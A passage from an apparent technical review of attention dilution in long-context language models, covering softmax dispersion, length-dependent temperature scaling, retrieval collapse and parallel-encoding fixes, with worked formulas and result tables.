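An average sink share or attention entropy for Kimi K3 would therefore describe about a quarter of its layers. Rizwan and colleagues have set thresholds for a test of the model, such as less than 5 percent of attention on the first token at every length, but have not reported results. Even a clear pass would leave the other layers unexamined, and those can matter a great deal, as they did in the smaller hybrids that Zeng and colleagues studied.

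## Why attention spreads out in long contexts

Layers that do use softmax attention give every token some weight, so each added token takes a little from the rest, and attention tends to become more diffuse as the text grows. Researchers call this dilution or dispersion, and many blame it for the mistakes language models make on long inputs.

### How a relevant token loses its weight

Suppose one relevant token's logit exceeds the logits of all n − 1 other tokens by the same margin Δ. Softmax then gives it the weight

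p = 1 / (1 + (n − 1) e^(−Δ))

The table shows what happens to this weight, and to the entropy of the row, when the text grows from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens.

| Tokens | Margin Δ | Weight of relevant token | Entropy (nats) | Share of maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7 | 0.52 | 3.98 | 0.58 |
| 128,000 | 7 | 0.0085 | 11.71 | 0.996 |
| 128,000 | 11.9 | 0.52 | 6.30 | 0.54 |

In the second row, the relevant token still has the largest weight, but more than 99 percent of the attention goes to other tokens. Entropy also rises as a share of its maximum, so the higher maximum in longer texts doesn't explain the increase.

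The same arithmetic works for groups of tokens with unequal logits. Park, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *SHARPDRAFT*, write the total weight p of the k highest-scoring tokens as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = F − ln(C / k)

where C is the number of remaining tokens and F measures how far the top group's logits stand above the rest. If F stays fixed, doubling C halves the odds, p / (1 − p). *Topology Hub Optimal Transport* (2026) reports almost exactly this pattern in a model that uses softmax to divide capacity among tokens. Between 128 and 8,192 tokens, a factor of 64, the odds on the relevant tokens fell by a factor of about 60. Accuracy fell from 98 to 84 percent, and at 131,000 tokens it was 12 percent.

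In real text, F can change as the text grows. Park and colleagues point out that a drop in the share of attention therefore doesn't prove that the number of tokens caused the drop.

### The dispersion theorem

A model might avoid dilution by learning larger margins for longer texts. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that a standard transformer can't do this indefinitely. If the highest and lowest logits in a row never differ by more than δ, every weight at temperature τ satisfies

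e^(−δ/τ) / n ≤ pᵢ ≤ e^(δ/τ) / n

so all the weights shrink toward zero as n grows.

The theorem shows that the logits have such a limit. It assumes a finite vocabulary, a fixed temperature above zero, heads that attend to the whole text, and a model made only of continuous feedforward layers and softmax attention. The finite vocabulary keeps the initial vectors in a bounded region, and continuous layers keep them bounded. Attention only averages value vectors, so adding tokens can't push its output outside the region those vectors occupy. Queries, keys and logits therefore stay within fixed limits, so for any small ε, there is a text length at which no token has a weight above ε.

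That length may be far longer than any real text. Veličković and colleagues measured the gap between the highest and lowest logits in two Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The gap averaged 5.7 in the 2-billion-parameter model, which would limit a head to giving any one of those tokens about 7 percent of its attention. But the largest gap was 14.8 in this model and 32.7 in the 7-billion-parameter one. Even a gap of 14.8 would let a head give one token 95 percent of its attention in a context of 128,000 tokens. Some heads could therefore stay sharp at the lengths people use, even though the theorem rules out sharp attention at unlimited length.

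### Setting the temperature from entropy

Veličković and colleagues also propose a partial remedy that uses entropy as both signal and lever. Their adaptive temperature measures the entropy H of each row and sets

τ = 1 / (−1.791 + 4.917H − 2.3H² + 0.481H³ − 0.037H⁴)

unless this would raise the temperature above 1. An entropy of 1 nat gives a temperature of 0.79, and 2 nats gives 0.48. They obtained the curve from inputs on which a small model failed to give the correct item the highest logit, by finding the temperature that would give that item the most weight.

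The small model had a single attention head and learned to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its accuracy fell from 98.6 percent on 16 items to 53.8 percent on 1,024 and 12.4 percent on 16,384. Adaptive temperature raised the last two figures to 57.7 and 14.0 percent. The gains are statistically significant, but most of the decline remains. Lowering the temperature never changes which item has the highest logit. The task also gets harder because the two largest items tend to be closer in value in larger sets.

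The same curve did not work well on Gemma 2B without retraining. The test was CLRS-Text, a set of thirty algorithms such as sorting a list. Numbers in it often span several tokens, so attention should not concentrate on a single token. Gemma fine-tuned with adaptive temperature in place did better than an ordinary fine-tuned version on nearly all thirty algorithms.

### Scaling logits by the logarithm of the length

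Another approach multiplies the logits by a number that grows with the text. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, uses

pᵢ = n^(s aᵢ) / Σⱼ n^(s aⱼ)

which amounts to a temperature of 1/(s ln n), where each head learns its own s. A token that leads all others by Δ then has a weight of approximately

p ≈ 1 / (1 + n^(1 − sΔ))

As the text grows, this weight approaches 1 if Δ is above 1/s and 0 if Δ is below 1/s, so the margin a token needs no longer depends on length.

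Nakanishi arrived at the logarithm by experiment. A model with 162 million parameters learned a separate multiplier for every context size up to 1,024 tokens, and the learned values closely followed a₁ ln n + a₂. Nakanishi then trained models of this size with and without Scalable-Softmax and tested whether they could find a seven-digit number in a long text. The model with Scalable-Softmax found it reasonably often at about ten times the training length, while the standard model failed beyond short texts. At 8,000 tokens, even the standard model's best head gave the number almost no attention.

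The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. Before the long-text tests, Nakanishi changed a setting of the models' position signals by a factor of 50 without retraining. The change made the standard model worse even on short texts, so the long-text tests also measure how well each model tolerates it.

### Why theories give different laws

Theoretical work supports several growth rates for the multiplier. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) derives log n from a simplified model. In that model, all tokens' vectors collapse toward one direction if the multiplier is too small, and each token attends only to itself if it is too large. Giorlandino and Goldt assume normally distributed logits and propose √(log n). YaRN, the method for extending a model's context, uses a multiplier that grows like (log n)².

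Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, show that the right rate depends on how many tokens have logits close to the highest one. Let N(t) be the number of tokens within t of the highest logit, including the top token itself. The critical multiplier is

Λ = max over t > 0 of ln N(t) / t

If the multiplier grows more slowly than Λ, the difference between the two largest weights vanishes. If it grows faster, entropy falls to zero.

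When all other logits are a fixed margin Δ below the highest, Λ is ln n / Δ, which gives the log n law. For 128,000 tokens and a margin of 7, that is 1.68, almost exactly the factor needed to raise the margin to the required 11.9. Normally distributed logits need a smaller increase because the gap between the highest logit and the average widens as n grows. If the other logits instead get closer to the highest one, the multiplier has to grow faster than log n. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) also concludes that the laws describe different arrangements of logits and don't contradict one another.

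A few tokens that score just below the relevant one can draw more attention away from it than many tokens that score far below it. Suppose that 100 of the 128,000 tokens score 1 below the relevant token and the rest score 7 below it. Multiplying the scores by 1.68 now gives the relevant token about 5 percent of the attention, and giving it half requires a multiplier of 4.6.

Hayase and Karakida considered a multiplier that grows like (log n)^ξ and compared the exponent ξ given by their formula with the one that worked best in two models. For Qwen-7B-Chat, perplexity was lowest with exponents of about 2.5 at 16,384 tokens and 2.0 at 32,768, while the formula, applied to the model's logits, gave about 2.3 and 1.75. For a small GPT model that learned its own multipliers, the best exponents were 0.35 to 0.46, and the formula gave 0.52 to 0.69.

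The formula correctly predicted whether each exponent was above or below 1, but the evidence is limited. The logarithm changes little over these lengths, which makes exponents hard to estimate, and the Qwen logits came from only nine documents. The small GPT model's exponents also don't directly contradict Nakanishi's result, because they were fitted without the constant term he included in his curve.

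The formula applies to one row at a time, and heads differ in how their logits are arranged. *AdaRoPE* (2026) likewise argues that no single length-dependent multiplier can suit every head.

### Sharper attention from the start of training

A fixed lower temperature may also help if the model trains with it. Ram, Xia and Soatto (2025) call this Focal Attention in *Learning to Focus*. Most of their experiments use a temperature of 0.4, which multiplies every gap between attention scores by 2.5. This delays dilution until the context is longer but doesn't prevent it. A token that scores 3 above each of the others gets half the weight among 21 tokens at a temperature of 1, and among about 1,800 at 0.4.

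The Focal Attention experiments used models with 2.7 billion parameters, trained on 315 billion tokens and then adapted to texts of 32,768 tokens. On long-text tasks, Focal Attention improved scores by 17 to 82 percent relative to the standard model. The largest gains were in retrieval and in learning a task from many examples in the prompt. Results were mixed for ranking passages by relevance, and Focal Attention did not improve scores for writing answers with citations at 32,000 tokens or more.

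Average accuracy on seven tests with short texts also rose, from 55.8 to 58.0 percent, so the benefit extends beyond long contexts. All of these models normalize their queries and keys, which can limit how large the logits get. Lowering the temperature relaxes that limit, which may account for part of the gain.

*TabICLv2* (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) adds length-dependent scaling to a model that makes predictions from tables and attends to rows of data instead of words. The scaling multiplies each query by a learned function of log n and by a factor between 0 and 2 that depends on the query. In a test with one relevant example and a growing number of irrelevant ones, the model without scaling became less accurate as its normalized attention entropy rose. The model with query-dependent scaling kept its entropy low and was still 100 percent accurate with 15,000 irrelevant examples.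 Nakanishi's simpler scaling worked less well at the largest sizes.

### Retrieval from a million tokens

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, studied dilution in much longer inputs. They trained BlockSearch, based on the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, to read a collection of documents and write the four-digit code of the one that answers a question. The collection had 256 documents in training and up to 10,000 in the tests, or about a million tokens. They also trained a dense retriever from the same Qwen3 model. It represents the question and each document as vectors and picks the document closest to the question, so it doesn't divide attention among the documents.

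On MS MARCO, a set of web search questions, BlockSearch found the right document 95.8 percent of the time among 500 documents, 18.8 percent among 5,000 and 0.2 percent among 10,000. The dense retriever scored 95.5, 38.5 and 20.2 percent. A larger collection evidently makes the search harder even without dilution, but BlockSearch's accuracy fell much further.

To find out why, Gollapudi and colleagues examined layer 19, where the model determines the first digit of the code. As the collection grew from 500 to 10,000 documents, the right document's contribution fell from 91 percent to 1 percent of the length of the layer's attention output. The output itself shrank by only 36 percent because content from wrong documents took the right document's place. With 5,000 documents, at least one of the layer's 16 heads ranked the right document first for 33 percent of questions, but the heads' summed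 scores ranked it first for only 6 percent. With 10,000 documents, at least one head ranked it first for only 8 percent of questions.

The number of documents explains less than half of the attention lost in Gollapudi and colleagues' measurements, although they attribute the collapse to dilution. In the six retrieval heads of layer 19, the right document's share of attention fell from 0.82 to 0.0018, a drop of 7.94 in the log-odds. Having 20 times as many documents accounts for ln 20, or 3.00, of that drop, which alone would have left the right document with a share of about 0.19. The remaining 4.94 came from a fall in the right document's logits relative to the others. Its highest logit dropped from 25.3 to 13.9.

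BlockSearch encodes each document separately, so a document's keys hardly depend on the size of the collection. The lower logit must therefore come from a change in the query vector, which the model computes after earlier layers have attended to the whole collection. Dilution in those layers may damage the query, but Gollapudi and colleagues did not test this.

They tried three changes. The first scales logits by the logarithm of the number of documents. The second uses document-level sparse attention, which ranks the documents by their logits at layer 16 and lets later layers attend only to the top 256. The third adds a learned sink to the softmax formula. The table shows how often, in percent, each version found the right document in the largest collections.

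| Method | Natural Questions (8,607 documents) | MS MARCO (10,000) | HotpotQA (10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlockSearch | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| With learned sink | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| With logarithmic scaling | 30.3 | 16.5 | 56.8 |
| With sparse attention | 34.6 | 18.8 | 78.5 |
| With scaling and sparse attention | 34.3 | 20.5 | 72.5 |
| Dense retriever | 39.6 | 20.2 | 79.5 |

Logarithmic scaling recovered most of the gap to the dense retriever on all three datasets, and sparse attention recovered more. The paper's text gives slightly different figures for some results, such as 17.8 percent for scaling on MS MARCO. The sink can shrink the head's output, as a gate would, but it can't raise the right document's share relative to the others.

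The success of scaling supports dilution as a cause, although even with scaling, the right document received a median of only 1.9 percent of the attention in layer 19. That median mainly describes failures, because the model with scaling still fails on most MS MARCO questions. Sparse attention is harder to interpret because it both removes most of the competing documents and returns the later layers to 256 documents, the number they had in training.

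Gollapudi and colleagues also report that Gemini 3 Flash, without any training on the task, fell from 95.0 to 16.2 percent on MS MARCO, and they treat this as the same collapse. But its scores stay within about four points of the dense retriever's at every collection size, so the difficulty of searching larger collections could explain most of the decline.

### How much of the failure is dilution

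A long context can hurt a model even when nothing dilutes its attention. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the facts and the question in short problems. Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy on them fell by 24 points. Reciting a text is easier than reasoning from it, though, so perfect recitation doesn't prove that the model's attention was as sharp when it worked on the problem.

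Their stronger test blocked all attention to the filler, so the model attended to the same tokens as in the short version and only the distance between the facts and the question changed. The table shows accuracy without filler and how many points it fell with 30,000 blocked tokens.

| Task | Llama, no filler | Llama, points lost | Mistral 7B, no filler | Mistral 7B, points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
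| Adding three listed numbers | 97.0 | 50.0 | 66.0 | 34.0 |
| School math problems | 86.1 | 19.6 | 64.5 | 15.1 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 62.8 | 21.1 | 53.8 | 11.8 |
| Programming | 57.3 | 50.0 | 34.8 | 7.9 |

These losses probably occurred because the models handle large distances poorly. Extra tokens in the softmax formula can't be the cause, because the formula included none. But a gap of 30,000 empty positions may also do harm because it is unlike anything in ordinary training text. On the programming task, Llama lost 50 points with blocked filler and only 19 with visible blank spaces.

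These models are older and fairly small, and the effect varies widely. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on the math problems and none on the additions, while Gemini 2.0 improved by 6 points on the math problems.

*LongGuard* (2026), a study of models that screen text for unsafe content, provides evidence that dilution matters too. As the amount of harmless filler grew, the models gave less attention to the unsafe passage. But when the passage was repeated throughout the text, its total share of attention was higher at 32,000 tokens than at about 250. The balance between relevant and irrelevant tokens therefore affected attention more than length did, as the dilution formula predicts.

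However, Dangal and Shakya's experiments suggested that less attention doesn't always mean worse retrieval, and misleading passages can draw attention away even in a short text. To separate dilution from distance, researchers could keep the facts and the question at fixed positions and block attention to different fractions of the filler between them. Any change in accuracy would then come from how many filler tokens the model attends to. Comparing blank spaces with passages that resemble the facts would show how much the filler's content matters.

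## Changing the attention temperature of a finished model

Lowering the attention temperature sharpens attention by widening every gap between logits, so it should counteract dilution without retraining. However, experiments on finished models give conflicting results. In one set, sharper attention made a model less accurate in every condition tested. In another, it helped slightly when models had processed their documents separately. In a third, flatter attention worked better.

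### Misleading passages in long inputs

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, studied inputs in which some passages resemble the one with the answer. Each input had a question, one passage with the answer, and enough other passages to reach a fixed length of up to 128,000 tokens. The misleading passages came from a keyword search of Wikipedia for the question, and GPT-4o-mini screened out any that contained the answer. The rest were either random Wikipedia passages or filler made of a few repeated sentences about grass, sky and sun. The researchers shuffled the passages and varied the share of misleading ones from 0 to 100 percent.

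The table shows the percentage accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B at 128,000 tokens with easy filler. If accuracy fell steadily, the first 10 percent of misleading passages would account for a tenth of the loss.

| Questions | No misleading passages | 10% misleading | 100% misleading | Share of loss in first 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 87.0 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 58% |
| TriviaQA | 96.0 | 83.5 | 77.5 | 68% |
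| PopQA | 92.0 | 78.5 | 75.0 | 79% |
| HotpotQA | 70.0 | 47.5 | 48.0 | all |

Two Qwen models, one with 80 billion parameters, also had most of their accuracy loss early. The pattern is less regular with shorter inputs. For example, at 16,000 tokens on Natural Questions, Llama lost 14.5 points in total but only 2 in the first 10 percent.

The softmax formula can explain the early loss. Suppose N passages of equal length compete with the one that holds the answer, and a share m of them is misleading. If the answer passage's logits exceed those of the filler by Δₑ and those of the misleading passages by Δₕ, its share of the attention is

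p = 1 / (1 + (1 − m) N e^(−Δₑ) + m N e^(−Δₕ))

The paper's version counts tokens instead of passages, which leaves out the length of the answer passage but gives a similar curve. Gao and colleagues measured both margins in Llama's retrieval heads. The answer passage scored about 7 to 10 higher than the filler but only 2 to 3 higher than the misleading passages. The two margins differed by 5.83 on average, so a misleading passage receives about 340 times as much attention as a filler passage.

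If the answer passage is one of 1,000, and its attention score is 8.3 higher than an ordinary passage's and 2.5 higher than a misleading one's, it gets 80 percent of the attention when no passages are misleading. Its share falls to 11 percent when a tenth of the passages are misleading and 1 percent when all the others are, so the first tenth causes most of the loss.

The answer passage still has the highest average logit, so sharpening attention should increase its share. At a temperature of 0.9, that share rises from 11 to 14 percent in the middle case. But when Gao and colleagues tried this temperature on Llama with Natural Questions and easy filler, accuracy fell for every mix of passages.

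### Why sharpening may have failed

Gao and colleagues suggest that the model learned to work at a temperature of 1, so any other setting disrupts it. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Veličković and colleagues' adaptive temperature also worked poorly on Gemma until they fine-tuned the model with it, which fits this explanation.

Ram and colleagues cut the temperature of a finished 2.7-billion-parameter model to 0.4 and trained it on another 1.3 billion tokens. Its average accuracy on seven short-text tests was 55.9 percent, compared with 55.4 after the same extra training at a temperature of 1. A model trained at 0.4 from the start reached 58.0, so training at the new temperature clearly matters for the full benefit. But the experiment doesn't show that the change itself does harm, because the adapted model was no worse than the unmodified one, and Ram and colleagues don't report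 its accuracy right after the cut.

Attention sinks are another possible explanation. Suppose a head gives the first token 0.9 of its attention and spreads the rest evenly over 999 others. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.9 reduces the combined share of those others from 0.10 to 0.04. Sharpening every head could therefore strengthen the sinks and cut off much of the useful content the heads pass on, even if a few retrieval heads become more accurate.

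The margins may also be misleadingly favorable, because they are averages over whole passages, whereas softmax gives the most weight to the individual tokens with the highest logits. A misleading passage with a lower average can still contain the token with the highest logit, and sharpening would then increase that token's weight.

Attention to the answer passage may not be the main limit on accuracy. In a separate test, Gao and colleagues shortened inputs from 131,000 tokens to 27,000 by removing either only misleading passages or only random ones. Accuracy improved about equally in both cases until the inputs were down to 47,000 tokens.

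When they removed only random passages, leaving about 26,000 tokens of misleading text in place each time, accuracy rose. If random passages compete for attention as weakly as the filler does, removing them should hardly change the attention on the answer, so length seems to do harm in some other way. Du and colleagues also found such harm when they blocked attention to filler, and sharpening can't undo it.

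### Sharpening everything or strengthening the relevant tokens

Ye and colleagues improved some scores without retraining by sharpening attention uniformly, which suggests that departing from the training temperature is not always harmful. They chose the temperature for each model and range of input lengths using MRCR, a synthetic test in which the model must find one conversation among many similar ones, then kept it for the other tasks. The table shows scores for Llama 3.1 8B on inputs of 128,000 tokens, with MRCR first.

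| Task | Unchanged | Uniform sharpening | Relevant tokens strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a conversation (MRCR) | 17.2 | 18.9 | 18.6 |
| Combining facts from passages | 46 | 51 | 52 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 61 | 56 | 62 |
| Open questions | 37.1 | 35.7 | 38.4 |
| Average | 40.3 | 40.4 | 42.8 |

Uniform sharpening moved individual scores by up to 5 points in either direction, and the gains and losses canceled out. Gao and colleagues used the same model, so the model's training can't fully explain why sharpening failed in their test. The task and the exact temperature must matter too.

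Ye and colleagues' measurements suggest why changing the temperature uniformly across heads is unreliable. On their path-following task, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a single step fell from over 90 percent to about 20 percent as the list of connections grew. Its retrieval heads still ranked the correct connection in the top 5 percent on most steps, but gave it less and less attention. In randomly chosen heads, the correct connection fell much further down the ranking. Sharpening attention could help the retrieval heads, but in the others it would mostly increase attention to irrelevant tokens.

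Their own method, DySCO, avoids this problem by applying the retrieval heads' ranking in every head. At each step, it increases attention to the smallest set of tokens that receives at least 95 or 97.5 percent of the retrieval heads' average attention, up to a limit of 8,192 tokens.

DySCO has to update its choice of tokens as the text progresses. When it chose them once and kept them, Qwen3-8B's score on the path task with 16,000 tokens fell from 33 to 23 percent. Some of the benefit on LongBench v2, a set of harder questions about long texts, doesn't depend on finding the best heads. Choosing tokens with random heads raised the score from 43.4 to 47.0, compared with 51.2 for retrieval heads.

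### Documents encoded separately

The case for sharpening attention is stronger when attention is more diffuse than it was in training. This happens in parallel encoding, which saves computation by splitting a long context into pieces and processing each one separately. Only the question at the end can attend to all the pieces. With P equal pieces, processing the context takes about 1/P as many query-key comparisons as processing it whole, and a service can store the results for documents it uses often.

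*Attention Entropy is a Key Factor* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports the effect of changing the attention temperature of Llama 3.1 8B without retraining it. The table shows results for inputs of 8,000 tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and the other columns show accuracy in percent.

| Pieces | Perplexity | Learning a task from examples | Questions about documents | Finding hidden facts |
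|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (normal) | 5.35 | 66.0 | 60.3 | 99.5 |
| 2 | 5.66 | 63.6 | 59.5 | 94.8 |
| 8 | 6.92 | 44.4 | 48.8 | 41.0 |
| 64 | 10.46 | 10.8 | 33.0 | 0.0 |

Attention from the question spread out more as the number of pieces grew. In the perplexity test, the correlation between entropy and performance was about 0.95. This is less impressive than it sounds, because splitting the text further changes many things, and anything that changes steadily with the number of pieces would also correlate with performance.

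Zhang and colleagues traced the higher entropy to shorter key vectors, which make the logits smaller and the weights more even. The first tokens of each piece were especially abnormal. A text normally has one attention sink, at its start, but here every piece has its own.

To test whether entropy matters, they tried two ways of lowering it without changing the temperature. They put the same short instruction before every piece, so that all pieces shared one sink, and they let the question attend only to the pieces with the highest attention scores, two by default. Both changes reduced entropy and recovered part of the lost performance. The shared instruction helped more with learning from examples, and selection helped more with finding facts.

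The best scores came with entropy above the minimum. With 64 pieces, the score on hidden facts was 21.6 percent when only one piece was allowed, 24.9 percent with two, and 5.3 percent with ten. Learning from examples worked best with five pieces (36.0 percent, against 26.0 percent with one), presumably because the model needs to see several examples.

These changes also affect more than entropy. A shared prefix changes the vectors of all the tokens after it, and selection removes distracting text. Zhang and colleagues also tested replacing the keys with those from normal encoding while keeping the value vectors from parallel encoding. Outside the perplexity test, this did not consistently beat their two remedies, so some of the damage is in the value vectors, and changing attention cannot repair it.

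### Temperature with a correction

*APE* (Yang, Chen and Chen, 2025) uses temperature to repair parallel encoding. A query normally attends strongly to the tokens just before it. In parallel encoding, the end of every piece seems close to the question, so attention spreads over all these endings. The method adds a shared prefix, which can be as simple as a few line breaks, and lowers the temperature to a value T below 1 for the tokens in the pieces. The temperature stays at 1 for the prefix, the question and the answer.

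This creates a side effect. Dividing only some logits by T changes how much attention the pieces receive in total, as well as how it is spread among them. If Z is the sum of exp(aⱼ/T) over all tokens in the pieces, APE replaces this total with

Z^S

where S is a scaling factor below 1, and shrinks the weights of all those tokens in proportion. If Z is 10,000 and S is 0.8, the total falls to about 1,585. T therefore sets the spread of attention within the pieces, and S adjusts the amount they receive together.

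The ablation adds the three parts one after another. The table shows the average accuracy of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, given five or eight examples of each task in the prompt.

| Version | School math (GSM8K) | Trivia (TriviaQA) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain parallel encoding | 38.25 | 67.99 | 63.09 |
| With shared prefix | 50.42 | 70.76 | 63.70 |
| With prefix and temperature | 51.15 | 71.03 | 64.49 |
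| With prefix, temperature and scaling | 53.62 | 72.64 | 66.62 |

The prefix added 5.2 points on average, the lower temperature added 0.6, and the scaling factor added 2.1. Fixing the sinks helped far more than sharpening attention. Yang and colleagues didn't test the scaling factor without the lower temperature, so its gain may come mostly from reducing the total attention on the pieces rather than from sharpening it.

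The complete method kept 93 percent of the accuracy of normal encoding on these tasks and 98 percent on questions about retrieved documents. It also made answering questions about a 128,000-token context up to 4.5 times as fast. But Yang and colleagues chose T and S for each task by searching on a small validation set, and they acknowledge that the results are sensitive to both. A service whose documents vary in length and number would have no obvious way to set T and S.

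### A best temperature for learning from examples

*Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (Demir and Doğan, 2025) studies which temperature is best when a prompt differs from the training data. In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt. In the paper's task, each example is a list of d numbers and a label equal to a weighted sum of those numbers plus noise. The weights are new in every prompt, and the model has to predict the last label.

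They analyzed a model with a single attention layer and a simplified softmax, in which the prediction depends linearly on 1/τ. The expected squared error is then

E(τ) = A/τ² − B/τ + C

where A, B and C depend on the model and the data. When A and B are positive, the error is lowest at τ = 2A/B. For inputs with variance v, task weights with variance w, noise with variance σ² and a prompt of length l, this becomes approximately

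τ ≈ v + (σ²/w + v d)/l

Noisier labels therefore raise the best temperature, making attention flatter, but this effect shrinks as the prompt gets longer. More variable inputs also raise the best temperature, at any prompt length. With 50 numbers per example, a prompt length of 100, little noise and both variances at 1, the formula gives a best temperature of about 1.5. Doubling the variance of the inputs raises it to 3.

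The recommended temperature of 1.5 is odd because it applies even when nothing has shifted, and Demir and Doğan set the model's weights for a temperature of 1. Those weights are designed for long prompts, so in shorter prompts part of the recommended change corrects the model itself. Temperature also has a different effect here than in retrieval. Because the simplified softmax is linear in 1/τ, a higher temperature mainly makes the prediction respond less to the examples, which is reasonable when the examples are unreliable.

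The first test on a standard transformer used a GPT-2 model trained on these number problems. Demir and Doğan tripled the variance of its inputs but did not add wrong labels. Before the temperature was adjusted, the model's error sometimes rose as it saw more examples. Adjusting the temperature reduced this problem.

They then gave Llama 2 7B science questions along with example answers, some of which were wrong but related to the question. Adjusting one temperature for all layers increased the share of exactly correct answers. When the prompt contained six examples, the best temperature rose with the number of wrong ones, as the theory predicts. The experiment used 12 runs per setting, but only one dataset and one fairly old language model.

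The formula doesn't apply directly to Llama, so they used a rule of thumb that sets the temperature in proportion to the variance of the logits divided by their mean. They call the rule preliminary. A basic problem is that adding the same number to every logit in a row changes the mean, and therefore the recommended temperature, even though it leaves the attention weights unchanged. The rule also doesn't specify the constant of proportionality. The results are stronger evidence that changing the temperature can help than that this rule is a reliable way to choose it.

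### Restoring normal attention

The results may conflict because a temperature change helps when it moves attention back toward the patterns seen in training and hurts when it moves attention away from them. This is an inference from separate studies, none of which tested it.

Parallel encoding fits the idea that changing the temperature helps when it brings attention back to normal, because it makes attention abnormally diffuse and modest sharpening helps a little. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the model read ordinary continuous text of a length it supports, so sharpening may have moved its attention away from normal. The theory of in-context learning fits in part. When the variance of the inputs grows by a factor of v, the typical size of the logits grows by the same factor. For long prompts, the best temperature is then v, which restores the logits to exactly their original scale.

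Restoring normal attention doesn't explain why a higher temperature helps with noisy labels. In the theoretical model, noisy labels leave the logits unchanged, yet the best temperature still rises. Attention is already normal in this case, and flattening it helps because the evidence is worse. Ye and colleagues' mixed results with uniform sharpening are also hard to explain as a return to normal attention, because they used the same temperature on tasks of the same length. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Demir and Doğan report the entropy of their language models before and after the change, so it is unclear whether their settings restored normal attention or departed from it.

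Which tokens the change affects probably also matters. APE leaves the prefix, and therefore the main sink, at its normal temperature, and DySCO strengthens attention only to tokens that look relevant. Both improved results more consistently than uniform sharpening did. Selectivity isn't enough, since Dangal and Shakya found little benefit from increasing attention to function words. However, those words were not chosen for their relevance to the question.

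There is less evidence on whether to change every head. DySCO uses a few heads to choose the tokens but changes the logits in every head. APE also applies one temperature throughout the model, as do Demir and Doğan. Gao and colleagues measured their favorable margins only in retrieval heads, about 1 to 2 percent of the total, but appear to have sharpened every head. Lowering the temperature in the retrieval heads alone would show whether sharpening fails even where the answer passage has the highest logits, or whether the damage comes from the other heads.
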